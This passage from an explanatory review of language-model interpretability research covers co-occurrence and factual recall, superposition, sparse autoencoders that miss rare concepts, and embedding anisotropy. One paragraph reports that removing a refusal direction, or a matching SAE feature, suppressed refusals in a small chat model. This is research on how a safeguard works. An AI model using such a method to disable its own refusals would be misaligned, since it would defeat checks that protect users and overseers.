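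The deletion also removed much more than the pairing. Removing every page that mentions both Dante and Florence takes away a large share of the web's information about Dante, so a model might miss the question because it knows less about him in general. And because the experiment removed all of a question's relevant documents, it shows the effect of having none, but not how many a model needs.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

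In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate causal effects from existing models. They drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, to work out what to hold constant. They applied the method to 32 masked language models, an older type that includes BERT and fills in a hidden word in a sentence.

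Their main hypothesis was that a model chooses the object that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the prompt asks. To test it, they compared each subject's most frequent partner with its second most frequent. For the web browser Safari, these are Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256). Let T be 1 for the most frequent partner and 0 for the runner-up, and let c be the range that the pair's count falls into, such as 100–1,000. The estimated effect is

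Σ_c [P(model chooses it | T = 1, c) − P(model chooses it | T = 0, c)] P(c).

The most frequent partner is often the right answer, so a model that had learned the facts would often produce it too. The team therefore added 194 prompt templates for which the most frequent partner is probably wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of". In one of their examples, the model completed this prompt with "France".

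Being the most frequent co-occurrence partner raised an object's chance of selection by 18.5 percentage points in BERT-base and 19.8 in BERT-large. Having the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 3.0 and 4.1 points. In one of the paper's examples, the training text contained the fact that Jayapura is the capital of Papua, an Indonesian province, in the exact words of the prompt, but the model still answered "Indonesia".

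These estimates assume that the graph includes every common cause, which can't be confirmed from the data. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved causes the "Achilles heel" of such studies. Their graph has no variable for the length of a name in tokens or for the amount of related text about it. They also combined the misleading prompts with ordinary ones, so some of the effect may come from facts the models had actually learned. Still, if models do favor a subject's most frequent partner regardless of the question, this could help explain why one relation's linear map often gives the right answers for another, as Christ and colleagues found.

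### Adding invented facts

When researchers add invented facts to training data, they know every mention of those facts that the model has seen. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted such facts while training an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. They took four texts about fictitious but realistic entities from a 2024 study by Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, and had another language model paraphrase each text 10,000 times.

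A control program decided how many paraphrases to insert. Every 1,000 training steps, it measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answers to 16 questions about the texts. If this probability was more than 5% below a target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, the program halved the number. The target rose steadily from 0 to 0.08 over the course of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk later limited the doubling and halving because it caused spikes.

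By the end, the probability had reached 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. A comparison model with the same initial weights and training batches, but without the inserted material, gave the correct answers a very small probability, so the inserted text caused the first model's knowledge.

This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text. If each paraphrase was 500 tokens long, the model was trained on about 13,000 paraphrases of each text. By comparison, OLMo-7B recalls most English facts that appear in more than about a hundred documents. But the OLMo-2 model is smaller and was trained on less data, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the machine-written paraphrases were less informative than natural text. It may also be harder to learn a fact about something that the rest of the training data never mentions.

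The experiment wasn't designed to find a threshold. The program added more text whenever the model fell behind, so the number of insertions both affected the model's learning and depended on it. Another experiment in the same training run is more useful here because Bordt and Pawelczyk fixed the number of repetitions in advance. They inserted questions from standard tests with the correct answers. Four repetitions improved the model's accuracy on these questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 improved it by 19. The repetitions added no new wording, so variety can't explain the difference. Repetition alone can therefore improve recall, at least of test questions in their original form.

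In the same run, the model also completed 74% of a set of passages word for word, although it had never seen those exact passages in training. This complicates deletion experiments, because a model can sometimes reproduce a text that researchers have removed from its training data, presumably by relying on similar text that remains.

### The same text, different networks

Co-occurrence alone may not be enough, because a network also needs a way to use it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with young children. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. A network could therefore use only the surrounding text to learn that the two tokens for "book" belong together.

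The test was whether the spoken word "book" became more likely when the scene contained a book than when it contained some other object. Transformers and Mamba-2, a newer design, learned the connection. LSTMs, an older design that compresses all earlier text into one running summary, hardly learned it, even though they trained on the same text with the same co-occurrences.

In the transformers, the connection depended on a few attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wu and colleagues switched off the seven or so heads that carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. The correct word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

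Early in training, words whose two tokens appeared together more often had stronger connections. This relationship later weakened while the connections kept improving, and Wu and colleagues conclude that later learning relies on more than co-occurrence. Alternatively, common words may have approached their maximum first. Co-occurrence counts would then have had fewer differences left to explain as rarer words caught up. The study measured predictions rather than linear structure.

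### Removing the pairs behind an analogy

The theories of word embeddings predict that linear structure doesn't depend on the two words of a pair appearing together. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues tested this by deleting every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Korchinski and colleagues report that embeddings trained on the remaining text still solved the analogies.

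Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on a table of PMI values from Wikipedia. For each type of analogy in a standard collection, such as countries and nationalities, they set the PMI of the matching pairs to zero, as if those words appeared together only by chance. This barely reduced accuracy on the analogies.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on how often the months co-occur with one another. In a co-occurrence table of the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, they reset all 144 entries that pair one month with another (or with itself) to the level expected by chance. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings built from the altered table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the months' vectors also came close to the original entries, so the embeddings had largely reconstructed the deleted information from the rest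 of the table.

The paper's abstract describes this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but the experiment only changed the table. Deleting a sentence such as "The ski season runs from December to March" would also remove evidence connecting "ski" with each month. The month test is therefore milder than the one by Chiang and colleagues.

### Why the missing pairs matter so little

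Each coordinate of these word vectors comes from an eigenvector v of the table M, scaled by its eigenvalue λ. By definition, an eigenvector satisfies

λ v(January) = Σⱼ M(January, j) v(j),

where the sum runs over all 25,000 words. January's position therefore depends on its association with every word in the vocabulary. Resetting the month entries removes only 12 terms from this sum. The terms for "ski" and other winter words remain, and they keep January on the winter side of the circle.

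The deletion can also change the eigenvectors themselves, but only slightly. Every entry of M lies between −2 and 2, so resetting 144 of them can't shift any eigenvalue by more than

√(144 × 2²) = 24.

The larger the gap between the eigenvalues of the circle's plane and the others, the less the deletion can tilt the plane. The sine of the tilt angle is at most about 24 divided by this gap, so a gap of 240 would allow a tilt of up to roughly 6 degrees. The gap grows in proportion to the number of words that vary with the seasons, while the 24 stays fixed, so the deletion has almost no effect in a large enough vocabulary.

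The argument for analogies is similar, although every word loses an entry. In Korchinski's attribute model, a vocabulary with 10 attributes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 words. Removing the pairs that differ only in gender changes 1,024 of the roughly one million matrix entries. The total size of the change is about √1,024 = 32, while the eigenvalues for the attributes are on the order of 1,000. As with random noise, the change matters less as the vocabulary grows.

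The argument works only if the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words. The deletion adds weak patterns to the table, which vectors with few dimensions leave out. Vectors with more dimensions start to include these patterns, and the analogies eventually fail. Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the gap left by the deleted month entries.

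Karkada and colleagues also showed that the circle survives even when the deleted entries are a large part of the table. They built a small table from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words. The deleted entries made up 144 of its 484 entries, or 30%, yet the months still formed a circle in the right order. The order was lost when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The information about the order of the months must therefore come from words whose use varies with the time of year.

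It isn't surprising that the seasonal words worked, because the team had picked them for how closely they followed the months. But randomly chosen words also helped, although less efficiently, which suggests that many ordinary words carry a little seasonal information. With seasonal words, the error was proportional to one over the square root of the number of words, so using four times as many halved it.

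Uneven coverage can still distort the finer details. Embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 lie in order along a curve, but the curve has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars.

### Recalling a fact and placing a word

The experiments on recall and on geometry tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on the importance of direct pairing. A model can place January on a circle using rough evidence about when in the year it falls, which thousands of words provide. Naming a company's chief executive requires one particular name, and there may be little evidence for it outside the sentences that mention both the company and the executive. Many trivia questions are like the second task, so it makes sense that deleting the relevant documents hurts recall.

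The experiments also removed different amounts of evidence. Kandpal and colleagues deleted whole documents, including any indirect clues in them, which probably exaggerates the importance of direct pairing for recall. Karkada and Korchinski changed only the entries for the pairs themselves, which leaves all the indirect evidence in place, but a real corpus that rarely mentions two things together may also have little indirect evidence about them.

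Country capitals fall in between. If a model never saw Kazakhstan and Astana in the same document, other text could still teach it that Astana has government ministries and that people there use the Kazakh currency. This might be enough to identify the capital, because few other cities have both properties. The model wouldn't learn the name of the country's best-known dentist this way.

An LRE's causality score depends on both kinds of learning. The relation must have a consistent form across all its subjects, and that consistency may come mostly from shared context. Each successful edit must also produce one particular object, which may require direct pairing. A low pair count could therefore lower the score even if the relation's overall direction is accurate. This would explain Merullo's correlation without contradicting the embedding experiments, but none of the experiments above measured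 LREs after changing the training data.

### Testing the maps directly

The missing experiment would pretrain transformers on text in which only the pair counts vary, and then measure the LREs. Researchers have done something similar for grammar. According to Elazar and colleagues, a 2021 study by Wei and colleagues retrained several models with controlled word frequencies to see how frequency affects subject-verb agreement.

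For factual relations, researchers could invent pairs of countries and capitals and have them appear together 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times. This range includes the roughly 4,000 joint mentions at which relations become reliably linear in OLMo-1B. Each name would need the same total number of mentions at every level, so pairs with low joint counts would need extra passages that mention only the country or only the capital. The names should also have the same number of tokens, and the number of phrasings should stay fixed as the joint count changes.

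This experiment may be feasible at a small scale. Suppose there are 10 invented relations at each of the four levels, with 40 pairs per relation and 10,000 mentions of every name. With 100-token passages, the experiment would need about 2.8 billion tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 3.7 billion tokens for their ten experiments, and their model's average accuracy on other tests fell only from 55.5% to 55.2%. Training took 15 days on eight GPUs. Several runs with different random starting weights would take more compute, but still far less than retraining OLMo-7B on 2 trillion tokens.

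Continuing to train an existing model would take less compute than training from scratch, and Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for doing this with OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. However, such a model has probably already learned a map from real countries to their capitals, and it could apply that map to the invented ones. The experiment would then show how a model adds new pairs to an existing map, not how the map forms. Even when training from scratch, some of the relations should have no real equivalent, so that the model can't reuse a map learned from real facts.

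The design could also test the embedding theories' prediction that regular relations are more linear than irregular ones with the same joint count. In half of the relations, the subject and object would share properties such as a region and a language, and in the other half they would have nothing in common. If the maps come mainly from shared context, the relations with shared properties should become linear at much lower counts, and the others might stay non-linear even after 10,000 joint mentions.

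## Which concepts get a direction of their own when a model has limited room?

Common concepts are more likely than rare ones to get a direction of their own. A hidden state has a few thousand dimensions, far fewer than the number of concepts in web text, so many concepts have to share directions. In small artificial networks, rare concepts get less space than common ones, and the rarest can get none. It is harder to establish what happens in large language models because the main tool for listing their directions, the sparse autoencoder, also has limited room and tends to miss rare concepts.

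### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in a network small enough to draw. Its input x is a list of n numbers called features, which stand for concepts. Each feature is zero in most examples and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to recover the list:

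h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Training minimizes the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is a weight for how important the feature is.

Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features. If the features are active in most examples, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and does not represent the other three. If all five are equally important and each is active in only 5% of examples, their directions form a regular pentagon, so each feature effectively gets two fifths of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than a network has dimensions.

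Superposition causes interference. The directions overlap, so when one feature is active, its neighbors look slightly active too. The ReLU and a negative b can remove small errors of this kind. Without the ReLU, superposition never lowers the error, and the network keeps only the m most important features.

### Rare features are cheap to store and cheap to lose

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an even smaller example. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network has a single number in which to store them. It can store the first feature and drop the second, for an average squared error of p. Or it can store the difference,

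h = f₁ − f₂,

and read the first feature from positive values of h and the second from negative values. This fails only when both features are 1, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. That happens with probability p² and produces an error of 2, so the average is 2p². If p is 5%, the error is 0.05 for dropping a feature and 0.005 for sharing.

The same calculation works for features of unequal frequency. If the probabilities are p₁ and p₂, sharing has an error of 2p₁p₂ and dropping the second feature has an error of p₂. Sharing therefore saves

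p₂(1 − 2p₁).

If the second feature is rarer, collisions happen less often, but storing the feature also helps less often, by the same proportion. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how common the first feature is, and the second feature's frequency affects only the size of the benefit.

When features compete for space, it matters how much storing each one reduces the error. Suppose the first feature is active 10% of the time, and there is room beside it for either a feature active 5% of the time or one active 0.1% of the time. Storing the more common one reduces the error by 0.04 and storing the rarer one reduces it by 0.0008, so the network with the lowest error drops the rarer one. It would store the rarer feature instead only if errors on that feature counted about 45 times as much.

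Elhage and colleagues saw both effects when they changed the frequency of one feature in the pentagon. As it became rarer, the other directions moved closer to it. Then the arrangement changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, and the model no longer represented the rare feature. When they made the feature more common, the other directions moved away from it.

Sharing a direction can also make a feature look weaker than it is. In the example with one stored number, the best linear estimate of either feature explains only half of its variation, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains about 95% when p is 5%. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score doesn't prove that a feature is absent. The problem is less serious for a probe that only classifies. A probe that checks whether h is above 0.5 detects the first feature correctly except when both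 features are present.

### Do language models drop rare tokens?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, gave the features in this toy model very unequal frequencies. In many of their tests, the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, which resembles Zipf's law when α is 1. They controlled the amount of superposition with an extra training term that pushed the length of each feature's direction towards 0 or 1.

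When the term pushed lengths towards 0, the network kept the common features and dropped the rest. An active feature had an average squared value of 4/3, so the error was

L = (4/3) Σ pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the dropped features. A wider network drops fewer features, but this helps slowly if the tail is long. With α = 1.2, the theory predicts that doubling the width removes only about 13% of the error.

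When the term pushed lengths towards 1, the network kept every feature. In a network of width m, roughly the m²/2 most common features got longer, nearly perpendicular directions with a typical overlap of about 1/√m, while rarer features got shorter directions that overlapped more. In this case, doubling the width roughly halved the error for a wide range of frequency distributions. At a width of 4,096, as in LLaMA-2 7B, these formulas would give about 8 million nearly perpendicular directions with a typical overlap of 0.016.

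Liu and colleagues compared the toy model with four families of language models of up to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature and examining the models' output-word vectors. The vectors overlapped by about as much as the second version of the toy model predicts, and the models' loss fell with width at nearly the predicted rate. Language models therefore seem to represent rare tokens too, with some interference between the vectors.

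This is weaker evidence about rare concepts. A language model needs a vector for every token in its vocabulary to predict it, but it has no vector reserved for a concept such as a particular kind of fraud. Liu and colleagues also had to force the toy network to keep its rare features. They don't explain why language models keep theirs without being forced to, though they suggest that the loss used for next-word prediction may be responsible.

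*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how that loss can favor sharing a neuron between features. A model has one neuron that is either on or off, and it must distinguish four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model can't tell the other three apart, and its loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

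The answer changes if the features aren't equally common. Suppose A occurs 70% of the time and the others 10% each. The loss is then 0.33 if the neuron responds to A alone and 0.44 if it responds to A and B, so the common feature gets its own signal and the three rare ones share the "off" state. That state shows that one of the three is present, but not which one.

### How a sparse autoencoder lists directions

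In a real language model, nobody knows the list of features in advance. Bricken and colleagues estimated it for a small model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x) is its activity, which is never negative. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to Σᵢ fᵢ(x), which keeps most activities at zero. The list of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and each entry is one SAE feature. Training requires no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what a feature means by looking at the text that activates it.

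Like the toy network, an SAE has limited room, because its dictionary has a fixed number of entries. Training reduces the average error, and an entry for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens almost never reduces the error, so training is likely to use the entry for something more common.

### London boroughs and chemical elements

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of three sizes on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a concept had its own feature, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five SAE features most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what activated each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, so a feature for mid-20th-century physicists in general didn't count as a feature for Feynman.

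Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million features.

They then examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with a single, mostly unambiguous name and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all four categories, common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

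The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was always slightly below one divided by the number of features in use, as the table shows. That number excludes the many entries in the larger dictionaries that were never active.

| Features in the dictionary | Share never active | Features in use | One divided by features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
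| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

After this adjustment, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If a concept's frequency is p and N features are in use, then

P(the concept has a feature) ≈ g(log pN),

where g is an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% when pN is slightly below 1. Reaching concepts that are ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many features. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion features in use.

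They speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law. Under that law, if a dictionary covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Real dictionaries don't add concepts strictly in order of frequency, because larger ones also divide common concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

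The number of features in use in the largest dictionary is also uncertain. Templeton and colleagues treated a feature as unused if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept mentioned on average once every 12 million tokens has a more than 40% chance of being absent from such a sample, so some of the "unused" features may represent very rare concepts.

### When the SAE misses a direction that exists

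A concept without an SAE feature may still be present in the model's hidden states. Templeton and colleagues point out that the model could represent it by combining broader features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. This fits the co-occurrence theories, in which a rare word can be placed along directions learned from common words.

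It is also unclear whether the model's training data or the SAE's matters. The SAEs for Claude were trained on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's own, so a concept that was rare in one dataset was rare in the other. The boroughs may be missing because of how Claude represents them or because they rarely appeared in the SAE's training data.

An experiment on refusal distinguishes between these explanations by keeping the model the same and changing the SAE's training data. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found a direction that controls chat models' refusal of many harmful requests. It is the average hidden state after harmful requests minus the average after harmless ones. Researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on general text, much of it from the web, and the other on chatbot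 conversations.

The SAE trained on general text needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature of the SAE trained on conversations did. Removing that single feature's direction from the model's hidden states suppressed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the original refusal direction. The closest feature in the general-text SAE seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, such as bombs and terrorism, even where no refusal was about to follow.

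The model had a refusal direction, since the researchers could compute it and use it without any SAE. General text contains few requests to a chatbot, so an SAE trained on it gained little from giving that direction an entry. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on conversations, with hidden states from the version of Qwen without chat training, reconstructed the direction better than one trained on general text with hidden states from the chat model. The evidence covers only one small model and one SAE for each combination of text and model, but a single clear case is enough to show that an SAE can miss a direction that the model uses.

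The reverse experiment would be more informative about how models represent rare concepts. Researchers could train several models, varying how often a concept appears in each model's training data, then train an SAE for each model on the same text, in which the concept is common. If the feature were still missing for the models trained on few examples of the concept, the SAE's training data couldn't be the reason.

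### SAEs for specialized subjects

If the SAE's data is the problem, choosing better data may be more practical than building a dictionary with a billion features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general SAE with 16,384 features for Google's Gemma 2B. They used about 9,000 tokens of physics papers to find similar passages in the SAE's original web data, then trained the SAE further on the 14 million tokens they found.

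For comparison, another copy of the SAE was trained further on the full web data. With the same number of active features, the specialized SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics text better. Its features also covered a larger share of the rare physics tokens, judging by which words each feature made the model more likely to produce. The full web data also contained the physics passages, so the gain came from making them a larger part of training. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when the test text was in a different format from the papers.

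Even within physics, some concepts are much rarer than others. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

L = (1/t) ln[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ) ].

Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, and t sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The poorly reconstructed example has 1% of the influence on training under an ordinary average and 99% with t = 1. Tilting improves the detection of rare concepts but makes the features less precise, and so less suited to fine control of the model. It also relies on large errors coming from rare concepts, when they could come from garbled text.

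The team also used specialized SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. The classifier was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender instead of profession to tell them apart. Removing gender information raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by 12.5%. This is good evidence that specialized training data helps, but weaker evidence about rare concepts, since gender is one of the most common things that text reveals about people. The team also chose which features to remove using examples with balanced labels, which may not exist for a rare concept.

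### Purple underparts

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE features with labels that people gave to photos. One collection shows birds labeled with 312 attributes, such as back color or bill shape. The team trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the vectors that two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, produce for the photos. For each attribute, they looked for up to three SAE features that were active on the birds with that attribute.

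Linear probes trained on the same image vectors identified the attributes much better than any of the SAEs did. The vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in a few features. The probes did have the advantage of learning from the labels.

One of the failures involved a rare attribute, purple underparts. None of the four photos that most strongly activated the matched features showed a bird with purple underparts, and Klotz and colleagues conclude that the SAE had seen too few examples to learn a feature for it. This is one example, and they don't report how match quality varies with frequency across all the attributes. The probe results are averages, so they don't show whether the image vectors encode purple underparts.

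Rarity is one possible explanation, but the SAEs also had trouble distinguishing where on a bird a color was. The features matched to orange upperparts responded to orange birds, including birds that were orange underneath. An SAE with a general feature for purple could similarly fail to distinguish purple underparts.

Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. For CLIP's vectors of the bird photos, two of the four SAE designs matched the labels best with only 256 or 512 features. As these dictionaries grew further, they also became worse at reconstructing photos they hadn't trained on, which suggests that the extra features had fitted quirks of a small set of photos. The dictionaries for Claude had far more data. Templeton and colleagues note that if an SAE needs a certain number of examples to learn a feature, learning ten times as many features will take about ten times as much data. More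 photos of purple birds may therefore help an SAE learn a feature for purple underparts.

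## How much of embedding space is organised by word frequency?

Word frequency shapes a few of the strongest directions in a language model's embedding space, out of hundreds or thousands. In many models, a linear regression can predict a token's frequency from its vector with a correlation of about 0.9. The strong directions can make the vectors of unrelated words look alike, but some of them also help the model predict text. How uneven the space becomes depends on both the training text and the training method.

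### How a shared direction distorts similarity

An embedding is the fixed vector that a model stores for a token. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For example, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a dot product of 9 and each has length √10, so their similarity is 0.9. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. If every word has a 3 in the first coordinate, that coordinate makes the words look alike even though it carries no information about how they differ.

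When vectors crowd into a few directions like this, the space is anisotropic. Anisotropy can be measured simply as the average cosine similarity of random pairs, which is near 0 in an evenly spread space. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) subtracts this average before interpreting any other similarity. For example, suppose a word's hidden states in different contexts have a similarity of 0.95, while random words have an average similarity of 0.99. The word's hidden states are then less similar to one another than those of unrelated words are, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that they hardly change with context.

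In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined several sets of word vectors, including word2vec and GloVe. The length of each set's mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. Every word in a set shares this mean, so it can't distinguish common words from rare ones. After subtracting it, Mu and Viswanath found that a handful of the 300 directions still held much of the variation. Plots of the two strongest directions showed words visibly sorted by frequency.

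### Do rare and common words lie in different regions?

*FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) reports that in one set of word2vec vectors, the nearest neighbors of "Peking" included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" was far away. More than 90% of rare words' nearest neighbors were also rare, but the team counted 80% of the vocabulary as rare, so most randomly chosen neighbors would be rare too.

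Where rare words lie in the space differs between models. In Gong's word2vec vectors, rare words stayed near the origin and common words moved away from it. In BERT, *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) found that rare words were farther from the origin. Vectors for the 100 most common words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for words ranked below 5,000th. The rare words were also farther from their three nearest neighbors (1.30, compared with 0.77), and Li and colleagues describe these gaps as "holes" in the space. Most of that difference comes from the rare words' longer vectors, because the distances divided by average vector length are 0.90 for rare words and 0.81 for common ones. In multilingual BERT, *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that common words were the ones far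 from the origin, as in word2vec.

The difference between word2vec and BERT may come from how often each updates a rare word's vector. Word2vec changes a word's vectors only when the word appears in the text or the program randomly draws it as a negative example. A language model assigns a probability to every token at every prediction, so a token's vector keeps changing even when the token is absent from the text.

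Token frequency can also be read from the embeddings of newer and much larger models. An analysis of 20 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, split each embedding matrix into its principal components, kept those significantly related to token frequency, and combined them in a regression. The resulting direction typically correlated at about 0.9 with the logarithm of token frequency. Chance can't explain a correlation this high, since a regression on meaningless components would reach only about 0.12 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. For most models, the token counts came from a public web corpus instead of the real training data, which probably lowered the correlations.

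A correlation of 0.9 means that the direction accounts for about 81% of the variation in log frequency. Most of the variation in the embeddings may still lie in other directions, so frequency could account for much less than 81% of it.

### Why training pushes rare tokens together

Suppose a model has the hidden state h and assigns each token i the probability pᵢ. If t is the correct next token, plain gradient descent moves the output vectors in proportion to

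(1 − p_t) h for the correct token, and −pᵢ h for every other token.

A token that makes up one millionth of the text is the correct next token at only one position in a million. Nearly every update to its vector therefore pushes it slightly away from the current hidden state. Another rare token is incorrect at almost all the same positions and receives almost the same pushes, so the two vectors move together whatever the words mean.

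Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, analysed the extreme case of a token that never appears. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, training can keep reducing the loss by moving the token's vector in that direction indefinitely. For the hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −1), the direction (−1, 0) works, but for (2, 0) and (−2, 0) no direction does, because the two states point in opposite directions. In general, such a direction exists only if the smallest convex shape containing all the hidden states excludes the origin. Gao and colleagues argue that the way transformers normalize their hidden states makes it almost certain that the origin is excluded. They also show that, under mild conditions, the vectors of rare words end up close together.

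In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the mechanism by training a small transformer with the embeddings of its rarest tokens frozen at their random starting values. They measured how evenly the embeddings wᵢ were spread with an isotropy score, which compares Σ exp(c·wᵢ) across directions c and equals 1 for an even spread. Freezing raised the score from 0.29 to 0.74. It also slightly improved predictions of common tokens, but the model could no longer learn the rare ones.

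The team then left the embeddings free to move but weakened the training updates that push a rare token's embedding away when another token is the correct answer. Isotropy rose from 0.38 to 0.81. For rare tokens, perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among) fell from 439 to 75. Overall perplexity stayed at 15.51 despite this improvement, because rare tokens make up so little of the text.

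### Text, optimizer or architecture?

The pushes on the embeddings in a single training step add up to zero. If the correct token has a probability of 0.6 and the only two others have 0.3 and 0.1, the pushes are +0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, where h is the hidden state. Plain gradient descent therefore can't move the mean of all the embeddings, but the mean does move in real language models. Daniel Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that this shared shift explains most of the anisotropy in transformer embeddings, and that the embeddings are spread almost evenly in all directions around their mean.

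Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, attribute the shift to Adam, the optimizer that most developers use. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. For embeddings, that average is roughly proportional to token frequency. If one token is a hundredth as common as another, Adam magnifies its gradients about ten times as much. The scaled gradients no longer cancel, so the mean embedding drifts. Coupled Adam removes the imbalance by using the same average for every token.

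| Model size and training tokens | Isotropy, Adam → Coupled Adam | Correlation of vector length with frequency | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.28 → 0.94 | −0.64 → 0.81 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 0.51 → 0.86 | −0.44 → 0.74 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.34 → 0.65 | −0.52 → 0.69 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

The optimizer clearly affects the geometry, although the results for the larger models come from single training runs and show little change in loss. Coupled Adam doesn't remove frequency from the embeddings, but it does reverse the pattern seen with ordinary Adam, so that common tokens rather than rare ones tend to have the longest vectors.

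Others attribute anisotropy to the architecture. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that it comes from self-attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), reports anisotropy even in models that read single characters or bytes and so have no long tail of rare tokens. In a reply titled "Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers", Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer pointed to large Pythia models, which are more isotropic than similar models. They attribute this to Pythia using separate matrices for input and output embeddings, whereas many models use one matrix for both.

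Both explanations could be right, since they partly concern different vectors. The optimizer argument is about stored embeddings, and the self-attention argument is about hidden states. Pythia shows that a transformer can avoid severe anisotropy, but self-attention may still contribute to anisotropy.

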